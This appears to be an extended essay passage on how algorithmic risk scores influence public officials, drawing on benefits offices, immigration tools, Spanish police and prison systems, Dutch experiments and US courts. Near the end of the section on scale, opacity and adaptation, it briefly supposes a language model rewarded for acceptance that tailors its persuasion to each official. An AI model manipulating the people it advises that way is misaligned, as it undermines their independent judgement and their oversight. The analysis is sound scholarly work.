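Odds of 1 to 6 mean a one-in-seven chance of fraud, or about 14%. An official who relies on the score sensibly will now pay the claim. She has used the score to set her starting estimate of 60%, then taken the letter into account. If she instead suspends the payment because the screen still recommends it, the recommendation has steered her.

Justified reliance therefore differs from steering in what would change the official's mind. If her reliance is justified, she follows the score less when she learns that it has become less accurate, or when she has evidence that the model lacked. An accurate tool can still steer her, because disregarding the letter is a mistake even if the model is right about most other claimants. A wrong result also doesn't prove that she was steered. If the cleaner had sent no letter and the file had contained nothing else in the cleaner's favour,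 the official would have followed reasonable advice that happened to be mistaken.

The office could test for steering by giving an official evidence that contradicts the score, or telling her that the score has become unreliable, and seeing whether her decisions change. Secretly replacing the scores with random numbers would be a less fair test, because an official with good grounds for trusting the score would follow the random numbers too, at least until she noticed that they didn't fit the files.

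### Why officials follow recommendations they could reject

Two older lines of research help explain why an official might fail that test. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), the political scientist Herbert Simon studied how people in organisations make decisions with limited time, information and ability to process it. His account of these limits became known as bounded rationality. People facing them often "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

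In her 1983 article "Ironies of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a task can leave the person supervising the equipment with a harder job, because people are bad at watching a machine for rare faults. Zerilli and colleagues later grouped such difficulties under the name "control problems", meaning that people who supervise a reliable system tend to become complacent, rely on it too much or be too hesitant to contradict it. *The agency of algorithms* combines this work with Simon's to explain why officials don't use their power to overrule.

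The simplest of these difficulties is limited capacity. The model derived its weights from thousands of past claims, while the official has one file and a few minutes. She can't recalculate the score of 82, and she couldn't judge from a list of the model's weights whether they were right. Bainbridge observed that an operator can't check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge "at some meta-level" whether its decisions are acceptable. The official can therefore ask only whether suspending the cleaner's payment would be absurd. Irregular earnings do sound a little suspicious, so the suspension would pass this check, which catches wild errors but not plausible ones.

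An official may also misunderstand the score. An 82 is a position on the software's scale, not necessarily an 82% chance of fraud. Even trained people make similar mistakes. Peeters cites Hannah-Moffat's finding that practitioners who used risk scores for offenders often confused correlation with causation, and Monahan and Skeem's finding that judges often confused risk with blame. Similarly, the official may go from thinking that claims like this one were often fraudulent to believing that the cleaner is hiding something.

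A separate problem is that officials' attention fades, especially as the software makes fewer mistakes. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a source of information for more than half an hour if very little happens. If the firm improves the model until only one recommendation in 50 is wrong, an official who handles 24 claims a day will get a wrong recommendation about every two days, and she may have stopped checking for mistakes by then.

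The better model doesn't necessarily do more harm. If the official never overruled either model, 144 honest claimants would lose their payments each month under the original and about seven under the improved one. But the office would be wrong to count on her to find those seven.

An official who is neither confused nor bored may still satisfice, which means settling for the first acceptable answer. The recommendation gives her one before she opens the file. To find a better answer, she would have to read payslips and perhaps telephone an employer. If she settles for the recommendation, she suspends the payment, even if she doesn't much trust the software. A French parliamentary report that Peeters quotes made the same point about judges, who find it much easier to follow an algorithm's recommendation than to examine a prisoner's record. A recommendation can also narrow the choices that someone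 considers. The AI Now Institute, a research group, reported that a high risk score could make a judge unwilling to consider probation. The benefits official might likewise forget that she could pay the cleaner now and ask for more documents later.

A hard-working official can avoid satisficing and still trust the software too much. She reads the whole file, including the employer's letter, and concludes that the model must have noticed something she missed. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it. Pazouki and colleagues, whom Peeters also quotes, describe operators who trust an automated system so much that they ignore other information, "including their own senses". According to the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, caseworkers who screened calls to an American child welfare hotline were sometimes tempted to change their assessment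 of a family to match the algorithm's. More time would help an official who was satisficing, but it wouldn't help this one much, because she has already read everything.

The slowest of these processes is the loss of skill, which Peeters calls the "currency problem" in a footnote. An official who has always worked with the score may never learn to recognise the ordinary pattern of a school cleaner's earnings. Her older colleagues once knew it but have had little reason to use that knowledge. After some years, the rules may still allow everyone in the office to overrule the software, but nobody there can judge well when to do so. It may then be reasonable for each official to follow the score, because her judgement has become worse than the model's. The steering has become justified reliance, and a test of individual officials would no longer detect a problem.

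These mechanisms are tendencies, and some officials resist them. Hannah-Moffat and colleagues found that Canadian correctional workers sometimes overruled predictions and relied on their own expertise. In New Zealand, child protection professionals had reservations about using models they couldn't explain to families. Both groups did non-routine work in which professional standards and personal contact gave them grounds for disagreeing with a score. An official who clears a queue of benefit claims has fewer such grounds, but only measurement can show how often she defers to the score.

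Peeters recommends training officials to supervise the algorithms they use, as pilots learn to supervise an aircraft's automatic systems. Training could stop officials from misreading 82 as a probability. It is less likely to keep their attention from fading, which Bainbridge thought happened even to motivated people.

### Steering by forms, deadlines and blame

An official can understand the score perfectly and still follow it against her own judgement, because the office has made disagreeing more work than agreeing. In the invented office, agreeing takes one click, while paying a flagged claim requires a written reason. Suppose an official handles 24 flagged claims in a six-hour day. Reading a file takes her 12 minutes, and writing a reason takes another ten. If she reads every file, she has 72 minutes left, enough to write seven reasons.

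Four in ten flagged claims are honest, so she will meet nine or ten honest claimants on a typical day. Even if she recognises all of them, she has time to pay only seven. She can miss her target, write worse reasons, skim some files or suspend payments she thinks are justified. She would face this choice even if all her beliefs about the claimants and the software were true.

Blame can have the same effect. If the official pays a claim that turns out to be fraudulent, the file will show that she overruled a warning and signed her name to the reason. If she suspends an honest claim, the file will show that she followed the recommendation. Let p be her estimate of the chance of fraud, L the cost to her of wrongly paying and K the cost to her of wrongly suspending. An official who wanted only to minimise her expected blame would pay when

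p × L < (1 − p) × K, which is the same as p < K / (K + L)

If wrongly paying and wrongly refusing are equally bad for the official, she pays whenever fraud is less likely than not, as the office's policy requires. If wrongly paying is nine times as bad for her, she pays only when the chance of fraud is below one in ten. The chance that the cleaner's claim is fraudulent is one in seven, so the cleaner loses her income, even though the official has weighed the employer's letter correctly and knows that the claim is probably honest.

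A manager could defend this arrangement on the grounds that written reasons discourage careless or corrupt overrides and give the software firm a record of where its model goes wrong. Paying a fraudulent claim may also be harder to reverse than a short suspension. These are sensible reasons to ask officials for an explanation, but they don't justify requiring one for only one of the two decisions, since a wrongful suspension can leave somebody unable to pay the rent.

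Steering by design is also easier to identify than automation bias. The head of the office could ask officials to justify suspensions instead of payments, while leaving the model, the scores and the files unchanged. The official would have the same evidence about each claimant, so if she now paid more claims, the form must have been steering her. The direction of the steering depends on the form, which people at the office choose, and not on the model. A score of 82 would be harder to overrule if officials had to justify payments than if they had to justify suspensions.

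### The Home Office's immigration tool

The UK Home Office, which is responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), in which agreeing and disagreeing differ in a similar way. A rule includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions, then recommends which immigration action staff might consider next. The results appear in order of priority, and managers can narrow them. A member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation.

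Much of what the public knows about IPIC comes from freedom of information requests. *Automating the hostile environment*, by Privacy International, a group that campaigns on surveillance and data, analyses documents that the Home Office released after a year of such requests. Officials have to explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that targets and backlogs make it tempting to approve recommendations uncritically.

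The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator that handles disputes about freedom of information, that IPIC only makes recommendations and that the department encourages staff to reject any they consider inappropriate (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). It also said that it sets no targets for how many they accept or reject, and that an accepted recommendation has no effect until somebody enters the action in the main casework system.

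These accounts are largely compatible. A department can tell its staff to reject bad recommendations while giving them a form that makes rejection more work. It can also have no target for acceptances while pressing staff to finish cases, which is enough to make the quicker answer attractive. But an official who accepts a recommendation must take an extra step if she wants to take action, which makes accepting less attractive. The longer period for changing a rejection could allow managers to press an official to reconsider, or it could make rejection feel safer because she can still undo it.

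The documents therefore show a design that could steer officials, but not how much it does. Measuring that would require knowing how often officials accept recommendations, and whether they would accept fewer if they had to explain accepting them as well as rejecting them. The regulator accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents, so it did not need to study how officials behave.

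The two sides also disagree about what the tool recommends. Privacy International says that the training materials mention deportations, immigration bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens stay if they lived in Britain before Brexit. The Home Office replied that IPIC doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and only suggests which case a caseworker should prioritise. The ICO agreed. If they are right, much of IPIC's influence comes before an official decides anything about a migrant, because it affects whose file the official opens next.

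### Cases that officials never see

The software also influences what an office does by choosing which files officials open. The official in the benefits office may overrule its recommendation on any of the 360 claims in front of her, but she can't overrule it on the 9,600 that went straight to payment, because they never appear on her screen. If one in a hundred of those claims is fraudulent, the office pays 96 fraudulent claims a month that no official approved, and a count of how often officials disagree with the software would not include any of them.

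Selection can affect honest people as well. Suppose the office has entered two tenants' rents wrongly and is underpaying each by £60 a month. The model picks one for review. The official notices the mistake and corrects it, while the other tenant goes on losing £60 a month. The official may have been careful and independent in every case she handled.

Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that DWP reviews existing Universal Credit claims to check whether people are getting the right amount, and that a claim at risk of being incorrect might involve fraud, an overpayment or an underpayment. DWP had reviewed more than a million cases when it announced that it had stopped over £1 billion in incorrect payments. It expects that figure to reach £13.6 billion by 2030.

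In November 2026 the department was testing an AI model that helps choose claims for these reviews. IBTimes UK reports that researchers have warned that it could disadvantage some claimants. Leaving the decisions to staff doesn't rule this out. Even if caseworkers decide every review fairly, a group that the model selects too often will face more demands for documents and more anxiety about losing income. If the model selects another group too rarely, staff will find fewer of the underpayments to that group.

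Outcome figures for different groups would help show whether this happens. In October 2026, a Member of Parliament asked the department how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and what the outcomes were by protected characteristic, the legal term for traits such as race, sex and disability. The department replied that AI does not refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and the answer published by UK Parliament included no such figures. It would be harder to give that reply to a question about claims selected for review. Outcomes for the selected claims would still reveal little about people whose claims the model did not select, so the department would also need to review some claims at random, as it does for benefit advances.

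The argument from steering doesn't fit selection well. The official can't depart from an output she never sees, so in this respect she is like the officials in the argument from exclusion. But selection can also strengthen steering. Six in ten of the claims she sees are fraudulent, compared with fewer than four in a hundred across the whole caseload. If she spends years looking only at flagged claims, she may come to think that fraud is common and find the next recommendation more convincing.

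Before offices had models, they still had to choose which cases to review. An official might have reviewed claims in alphabetical order, followed up anonymous tips or picked the files that looked odd to her. All these methods overlook some people, and the last two can be very unfair. A model changes who the office overlooks, and it might overlook fewer people who need a review. But it removes the chance that an official will notice an unflagged claim while looking for something else.

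### A checklist, a ticked box and a senior colleague

Suppose the benefits office has no computer. Officials fill in a paper checklist that adds 30 points for irregular earnings, 25 for a recent change of address and so on, and a total of 70 means "suspend". An official who wants to pay anyway has to write her reasons on the back. She is as free to overrule the checklist as a later official is to overrule the computer, and most of the same mechanisms affect her. She can't check the research behind the points, she is busy, the total looks scientific, and if she ignores it and turns out to be wrong, the checklist will be in the file. By the argument from steering, the checklist acts on her, so it is an agent.

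Even a pre-ticked box can have the same effect. If a form comes with "suspend payment" already ticked, the official has to cross it out to choose anything else. The tick contains no information about the claimant, but it may still change what a tired official does.

A senior colleague could take the form's place and steer the official in much the same way as the score does. If he glances at the cleaner's file and says, "I'd suspend that one," she may defer to him because he is usually right, which could be justified reliance, or because he will write her annual appraisal. He would be an agent even if everybody ignored him, because he can consider the file, form an opinion and change it when she explains that schools close for the holidays.

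Steering is therefore a poor sign of agency, since both a printed tick and a person can steer officials. A supporter of the argument can consistently say that checklists are agents too, in Latour's causal sense of the word. But the argument would then show only that algorithms have a kind of agency that paper forms already had. To show that algorithms have agency in a stronger sense, the supporter has to identify something that they do and checklists don't.

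### Scale, opacity and adaptation

Scale may be one difference between a model's advice and a senior colleague's. A senior colleague can influence only the few people who ask for his advice, and his counterparts in other offices will have different prejudices. A model can give every office in the country the same advice at the same time. Its errors then all point in the same direction, so a cleaner who moves to another city will meet the same suspicion there. This difference is serious in practice, but it isn't unique to algorithms, since a government that sends a bad checklist to every office can spread a mistake just as widely, if more slowly.

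Opacity is a stronger reason to treat a learned model differently from a paper checklist. An official who sees that the checklist adds 30 points for irregular earnings can subtract them when she knows the reason for the cleaner's hours. She can't tell from the model's score of 82 which points to subtract, or whether the model has already allowed for the cleaner working in a school. Opacity therefore makes it harder to combine the score with other evidence, which makes it harder to distinguish relying on the score from being steered by it.

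But opacity comes in degrees, and algorithms aren't the only source of it. The senior colleague may be unable to explain his hunch, and whoever wrote the checklist may never have published their research. A firm could make its algorithm less opaque by displaying the three factors that raised a claimant's score the most. Secrecy can also be a choice. People wrote the rules that IPIC follows, but the ICO allowed the Home Office to withhold from the public some details of how IPIC prioritises cases, because migrants might use them to avoid enforcement.

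Adaptation may matter more. If the firm counts every suspended claim as fraudulent when it retrains the model, officials who follow the score create a loop like the one in the two-group example, and the more often they follow it, the more accurate the model appears. But a committee that revised a paper checklist from the same records would make the same mistake. The software only lets the office repeat it faster and with less discussion.

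All three replies treat the differences as matters of degree, which seems right for the systems in this section. The benefits model, IPIC and a printed form all influence officials, but none has any tendency to seek that influence. The model returns 82 whether or not the official is likely to obey, and it doesn't try another approach if she pays the claim.

A system that did try another approach would be harder to compare to a checklist. A firm might train a language model to write recommendations and reward it whenever an official accepts one. The model might learn that one official responds to legal citations and another to stories of past fraud, and word its recommendations to suit each. If the first official started to reject its citations, it would switch to statistics. The goal of winning acceptance would then predict how the system behaves with an official it has never dealt with,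 and its influence would no longer be a side effect of how the office works. Such a system might be an agent in the stronger, intentional sense, because it would vary its methods to reach a goal. It could still be an agent if every official learned to ignore it, since their obedience would be evidence of how well it reached that goal.

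## How much influence algorithms have on officials' decisions

An algorithm's influence on officials is the difference between what they decide with its recommendation and what they would decide without it. Influence is broader than steering because it includes cases where officials change their minds for good reasons. It is hard to measure because the same official cannot make a first decision on the same case both with and without the recommendation.

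Suppose two benefits offices each handle 1,000 flagged claims a year, and officials in both agree with the software's recommendation on 950 of them. The first office has experienced staff, who would have reached the same outcome in 940 cases without seeing the recommendation. The second has just replaced most of its staff, and the new officials would have done so in only 600.

| | First office | Second office |
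|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the recommendation on screen | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement if officials had not seen it | 94% | 60% |
| Influence | 1 point | 35 points |
| Decisions changed, out of 1,000 | 10 to 110 | 350 to 450 |

The last row gives a range because influence on the agreement rate is a net figure. In the first office, the software may have led officials to agree in ten cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, and changed no other decisions. Or it may have led them to agree in all 60 such cases and to disagree in 50 where they would otherwise have agreed, since 940 + 60 − 50 is also 950.

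An agency usually knows only how often its officials' decisions match the software's recommendations. To estimate how often they would match without the software, it could hide the recommendation in some randomly chosen cases, or compare decisions from before and after it started using the software.

### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, explains that the software scored each person on 24 pieces of information, including age, disability and interview answers. The first profile was for people who could find work quickly. People in the second got most of the available help. The third was for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

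A clerk could accept or reject the profile. Early statistics indicated that clerks overrode it in just under one in 100 cases.

Some of that agreement would have happened anyway. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. A clerk who assigned profiles at random in those proportions would match the software in about 53% of cases:

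0.02² + 0.65² + 0.33² ≈ 0.53

The software's influence was therefore at most about 46 points, unless clerks deciding on their own would have agreed with it less often than chance. It could have been far smaller, because a clerk who knew the job market would presumably have agreed with many of the profiles.

The override rate doesn't show that clerks trusted the software either. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked time to consider the profiles in detail, and feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The software could still have had a large effect on decisions despite these complaints, because a clerk who thinks a profile is wrong but accepts it to avoid trouble has been influenced by it.

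Clerks could also influence the algorithm, because they supplied some of its data. When an unemployed person explained what stopped them from finding work, the clerk had to match the answer to one of 22 options. Suppose a clerk wants a different profile for ten people out of 100. He gets it for nine by choosing another option and for the tenth by openly overriding the software. The official record would show 99% agreement, although in nine of those cases the clerk influenced the algorithm rather than the other way around.

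### Spanish police and domestic violence

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer asks her a set of questions and enters the answers, and the software returns a risk level. Each level has its own protective measures, from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

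Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, states in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that the risk score remains unaltered 95% of the time. It concludes that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and are "delegating their agency onto the system". That may be right, but the figure alone isn't enough to establish it, because it could describe either of the two invented offices. Eticas also restates the figure as 95% of officers, which is a different claim, because the changes to the other 5% of scores could have come from a few sceptical officers or from every officer.

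The figure is also too old to show how officers respond to the current version of the system, VioGén 2. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, repeats it from the Eticas audit as evidence that human oversight had become a formality. By then the Interior Ministry had added a separate scale for lethal violence, in 2019, and replaced the whole protocol in January 2025 with the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). VioGén 2 has no "no risk" category and requires officers to collect more information about the woman's circumstances.

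An even greater difficulty is that officers could not disagree freely. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues point out that in the version used until 2024, an officer could raise the risk level but not lower it. Suppose officers thought that 5% of the scores were too low and 10% were too high. They could raise the low scores but would have to leave the high ones, so the record would show 95% agreement even though they agreed with only 85% of the scores. For an officer who wanted to lower a score, VioGén worked like a system that excludes humans. The rule has an obvious justification, since it stops officers from playing down a woman's risk.

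According to Martínez Garay and colleagues, 94 of the women killed by a partner or former partner between 2007 and 2016 had previously reported violence. VioGén had rated 40 of them "no risk", its lowest level, and 24 "low", the next level up. Sanz Gallardo cites Lobna Hemid, whom the system had rated low risk before she was killed in 2022. These deaths show that a low rating can be badly wrong, but not how much the ratings influenced the police, which depends on how much protection officers would have offered without them. Outside researchers have had little chance to find out. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

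### Catalan prisons

RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and prison staff use it when advising on matters such as parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* says that professionals make the final decision and can disagree with the algorithm, but that their evaluation seems to match its result in the great majority of cases. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff had departed from the result in 3.2% of cases.

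As in Spain's police stations, when a decision matches the RisCanvi assessment, staff may have deferred to the tool or reached the same view independently. Some agreement is likely whatever they think of the tool, because the assessment uses information staff already have about the prisoner's record, family and behaviour.

The override rate also covers only assessments that staff carried out. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that, of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, either because staff had never done one or because it had passed its six-month limit. An algorithm can't influence decisions about a prisoner it hasn't scored. These prisoners may not be typical, but their cases show that staff can override very few scores and still leave many prisoners without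 a valid one.

The same score can also influence some officials more than others. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, found that RisCanvi identified low-risk prisoners fairly well, but many people it rated as high risk did not reoffend. According to the report, the people who run the tool seemed to understand this, whereas prosecutors tended to give high and medium ratings great importance without allowing for the errors. Counting how often prison staff override RisCanvi would not measure its influence on a prosecutor who opposes a prisoner's release.

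### Three Dutch experiments

Experiments can come closer to measuring cause, because the researcher controls what people see. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on the board of a school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two.

For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted her future performance. They read that the scores were 95% accurate. The two sources conflicted, since the teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation. A randomly chosen half of the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that human consultants had.

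If people are especially inclined to defer to machines, more of the algorithm group should have dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Neither group of citizens deferred more to the algorithm, and the civil servants deferred to it less. Most participants in every group dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The citizens' results can't rule out a small effect, because the range of uncertainty for both studies combined is from about two percentage points less deference to the algorithm to about four points more.

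The score may have influenced even fewer participants than the number who followed it. In the first study, 11.2% of the algorithm group dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Nearly as many participants made that choice as followed the score, so some who appeared to follow it may have chosen carelessly or for their own reasons.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc criticise earlier experiments for comparing algorithmic advice with no advice, because any effect might come from expert advice in general. Their own design isolates the effect of calling the advice algorithmic. But it has no group that saw only the written evaluations, so it can't measure how decisions made with a recommendation differ from those made without one. Their Dutch comparison is still more relevant than the earlier ones to the claim that algorithms have a special kind of power over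 officials, and it doesn't support that claim.

#### Advice that fits a stereotype

The second and third studies also tested for "selective adherence", a tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the researchers gave the teacher with the lowest score a common Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a typical Dutch one. They analysed only participants of Dutch descent.

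Among 792 citizens, 12.3% dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had a Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, because the difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold on the one-sided test that the researchers had planned (p = 0.042) but not on the more common two-sided test (p = 0.083).

The researchers also expected an algorithm to worsen the bias by making prejudice look objective. But the Moroccan name raised the share who followed the algorithm only from 10.6% to 11.6%, while it raised the share who followed the consultants from 6.2% to 12.9%. The difference between those increases could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that algorithms worsen or reduce the bias.

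The pattern reversed among the 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent, with 5.0% dismissing the low-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had a Dutch name. They answered the survey weeks after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government, and a third of all the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but nobody had run the experiment on civil servants before the scandal, so they might always have differed from other citizens.

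The online survey experiments also left out most of the conditions that led Polish clerks to accept their software's profiles. Participants made a single choice, had no queue of cases or supervisor, and didn't have to justify ignoring the score. The experiments are good evidence that people don't automatically obey algorithms, but only weak evidence of what happens in a busy office.

### Judges with risk scores

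In many American courts, judges see a score estimating how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime if released before trial. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider such scores. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after the change, using records of more than a million criminal cases. As Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recount, judges released more defendants immediately after the reform, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years.

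They also cite her study as showing that judges accepted low scores more readily for white defendants than for Black ones. Stevenson's own conclusion was more cautious. She found that the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for the different amounts by which judges in different parts of the state had changed their practices.

In a comparison over time, the effect of a score can be confused with the effects of other changes. An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by randomly selecting the cases in which the judge received the score. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases and reported in 2023 that providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were signs that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom it rated as risky, and such opposite changes can offset each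 other in the overall figure. A later analysis of the same trial by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score or a large language model would have made them less accurate.

The effect may be small partly because the score is based on the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, most of which a judge can find in the file. Dane County may therefore resemble the first invented office, where the software mostly recommended what officials would have done anyway.

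Risk scores had a larger effect in Virginia, where judges used them in sentencing. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led to longer sentences for high-scoring defendants and shorter sentences for low-scoring ones. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Part of the reason was that judges remained lenient with young defendants. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but judges have long regarded it as a reason for a lighter sentence. Their leniency didn't necessarily mean they had misjudged the risk, because the score measured only one of the things they cared about.

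### Calls about children in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a predictive model since August 2016 to help staff handle calls about suspected child abuse and neglect. A call screener takes down the allegation, and the model uses government records about the family to produce a score from 1 to 20. The screener then decides whether to send someone to investigate. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to.

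In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that the screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely after the county introduced the model than before. This is a direct sign of influence, although a comparison over time can't rule out other causes.

For a while, the software miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later worked out what each score should have been, then compared calls that had the same score on the screen but different correct scores. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval, so they were not simply obeying the screen.

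The screeners didn't know about the fault and couldn't see the correct scores. But they had the caller's account, which the model lacked, and could look at the family's records themselves. The finding therefore shows that people with other evidence can catch some of a model's errors, as advocates of human oversight hope, but it doesn't show that the screeners caught all of them.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of a county's child welfare decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm couldn't take into account.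 This comparison shows how much the workers changed the algorithm's results. Finding out how much the algorithm influenced the workers would require knowing what the gap would have been if they had worked without it.

### Advice from a chatbot

A language model can give an official an answer in words instead of a numerical score. In *LLMs in social services*, Jennah Gosciak and colleagues tested how such answers affected caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. The caseworkers weren't public officials, but they dealt with the same complicated eligibility rules.

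The caseworkers answered difficult multiple-choice questions about those rules. A control group worked without help and got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestions, and the researchers varied how many of these were correct. The difference between the groups directly measures the suggestions' influence.

Caseworkers' accuracy rose by 27 percentage points, to about 76%, when they had suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time. They would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion, so they must have rejected many correct ones. But wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two thirds on easy questions, which the control group usually got right.

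The same caseworkers therefore trusted the chatbot too little on some questions and too much on others. If an agency only told its staff to be more sceptical, they might accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more correct ones. The caseworkers needed a way to tell which suggestions were wrong, and a fluent answer may offer few clues.

*A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) tested how well people could predict whether released prisoners would reoffend, with support from a machine-learning version of the RisCanvi risk assessment tool. Students and professionals in relevant fields made more accurate predictions than people recruited through a crowdsourcing website. In group discussions, professionals rejected the idea of a fully automated system but saw a use for algorithms in training and in double-checking difficult cases.

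### How officials resist

The sociologist Angèle Christin observed how people in American criminal courts and in newsrooms used the algorithms they had been given. *Algorithms in Practice* (2017) describes three ways they resisted. They dragged their feet, for instance by ignoring a risk score in the file. They gamed the tool by changing its inputs. They also criticised it openly, often because they thought it was crude or that its makers didn't understand the work.

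AlgorithmWatch reports a similar pattern in Poland, where the computer made the final decision in many areas, while in others its profile was only one part of a broader assessment. Staff sometimes adjusted the result to meet the unemployed person's expectations, so the two could in effect negotiate the outcome and work around the software. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the interview questions and scoring rules through freedom of information law. After these were published, some applicants learned to choose answers that led to the profile they wanted.

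AlgorithmWatch concludes that profiling never became the centralised sorting machine its creators wanted. Yet officials overrode fewer than 1% of the software's results, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion unless much of the resistance took place before the software produced a result.

Officials' resistance to an algorithm doesn't always improve decisions. A clerk who changes an answer to help one applicant may do so because she likes him, and an applicant with a less sympathetic clerk gets no such help. An open override at least leaves a record that a supervisor can check for favouritism, while a changed answer leaves no such record. If the changed answers are later used to train a new model, it will learn from data that clerks entered to get a particular result.

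Gaming the software also takes time and attention. Polish clerks who knew which of the 22 options led to a better profile had reorganised part of their work around the software, even if everyone got the help the clerk had intended. It affected how clerks reached their decisions a good deal, though it had little influence on the decisions themselves.

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) reports on eight months of research at a child welfare agency in the American Midwest, where the researchers attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 people. Staff used four algorithms in their daily work, for tasks such as judging the stability of foster placements. The researchers concluded that algorithms could support workers' judgement if the agency's procedures also supported it, but that relying on algorithms to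 serve those procedures could damage that judgement. They also cite earlier work in which tools frustrated caseworkers because they did not account for scarce resources. Caseworkers can easily ignore a recommendation for a service with no free places, even if the model is accurate.

### What raises or lowers influence

Every Polish job centre used the same profiling software, so differences in how offices used it must have come from something other than the software. *How Context Matters*, published in the Journal of European Social Policy in July 2025, studied this system using statistics and qualitative research. It argues that earlier work concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting. It identifies policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology itself as factors that shaped how well staff could oversee the algorithm. The findings imply that a law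 requiring a human in the loop may achieve little if the office gives that person no real opportunity to disagree.

Having enough time probably helps officials question an algorithm's recommendation. Polish clerks said they accepted profiles mainly because they lacked time, and Eticas cites research suggesting that Spanish officers questioned VioGén less as their workload grew. Neither finding comes from an experiment, and overworked offices may differ from others in many ways besides workload. An agency could test the idea cheaply by giving some randomly chosen officials fewer cases and comparing how often they and their colleagues depart from the recommendation.

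Requiring officials to get permission before disagreeing with an algorithm should also increase its influence, but the screeners in Allegheny County needed permission and still didn't follow the algorithm blindly. They had independent information from the telephone call, and the Dutch participants had it from the personnel officer's evaluation, which stood next to the score. Algorithms are likely to have more influence where officials have only the information the software has, as when a benefits clerk reads a form that the model has already scored.

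Officials also seem to defer less when they know that similar tools have failed. Among the Dutch civil servants who had not previously heard of public bodies using algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm's score and 8.8% followed the consultants' score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clear gap appeared only when the sample included people who knew about government algorithms. Those people may have differed in other ways, since the researchers couldn't randomly assign who had heard of a scandal.

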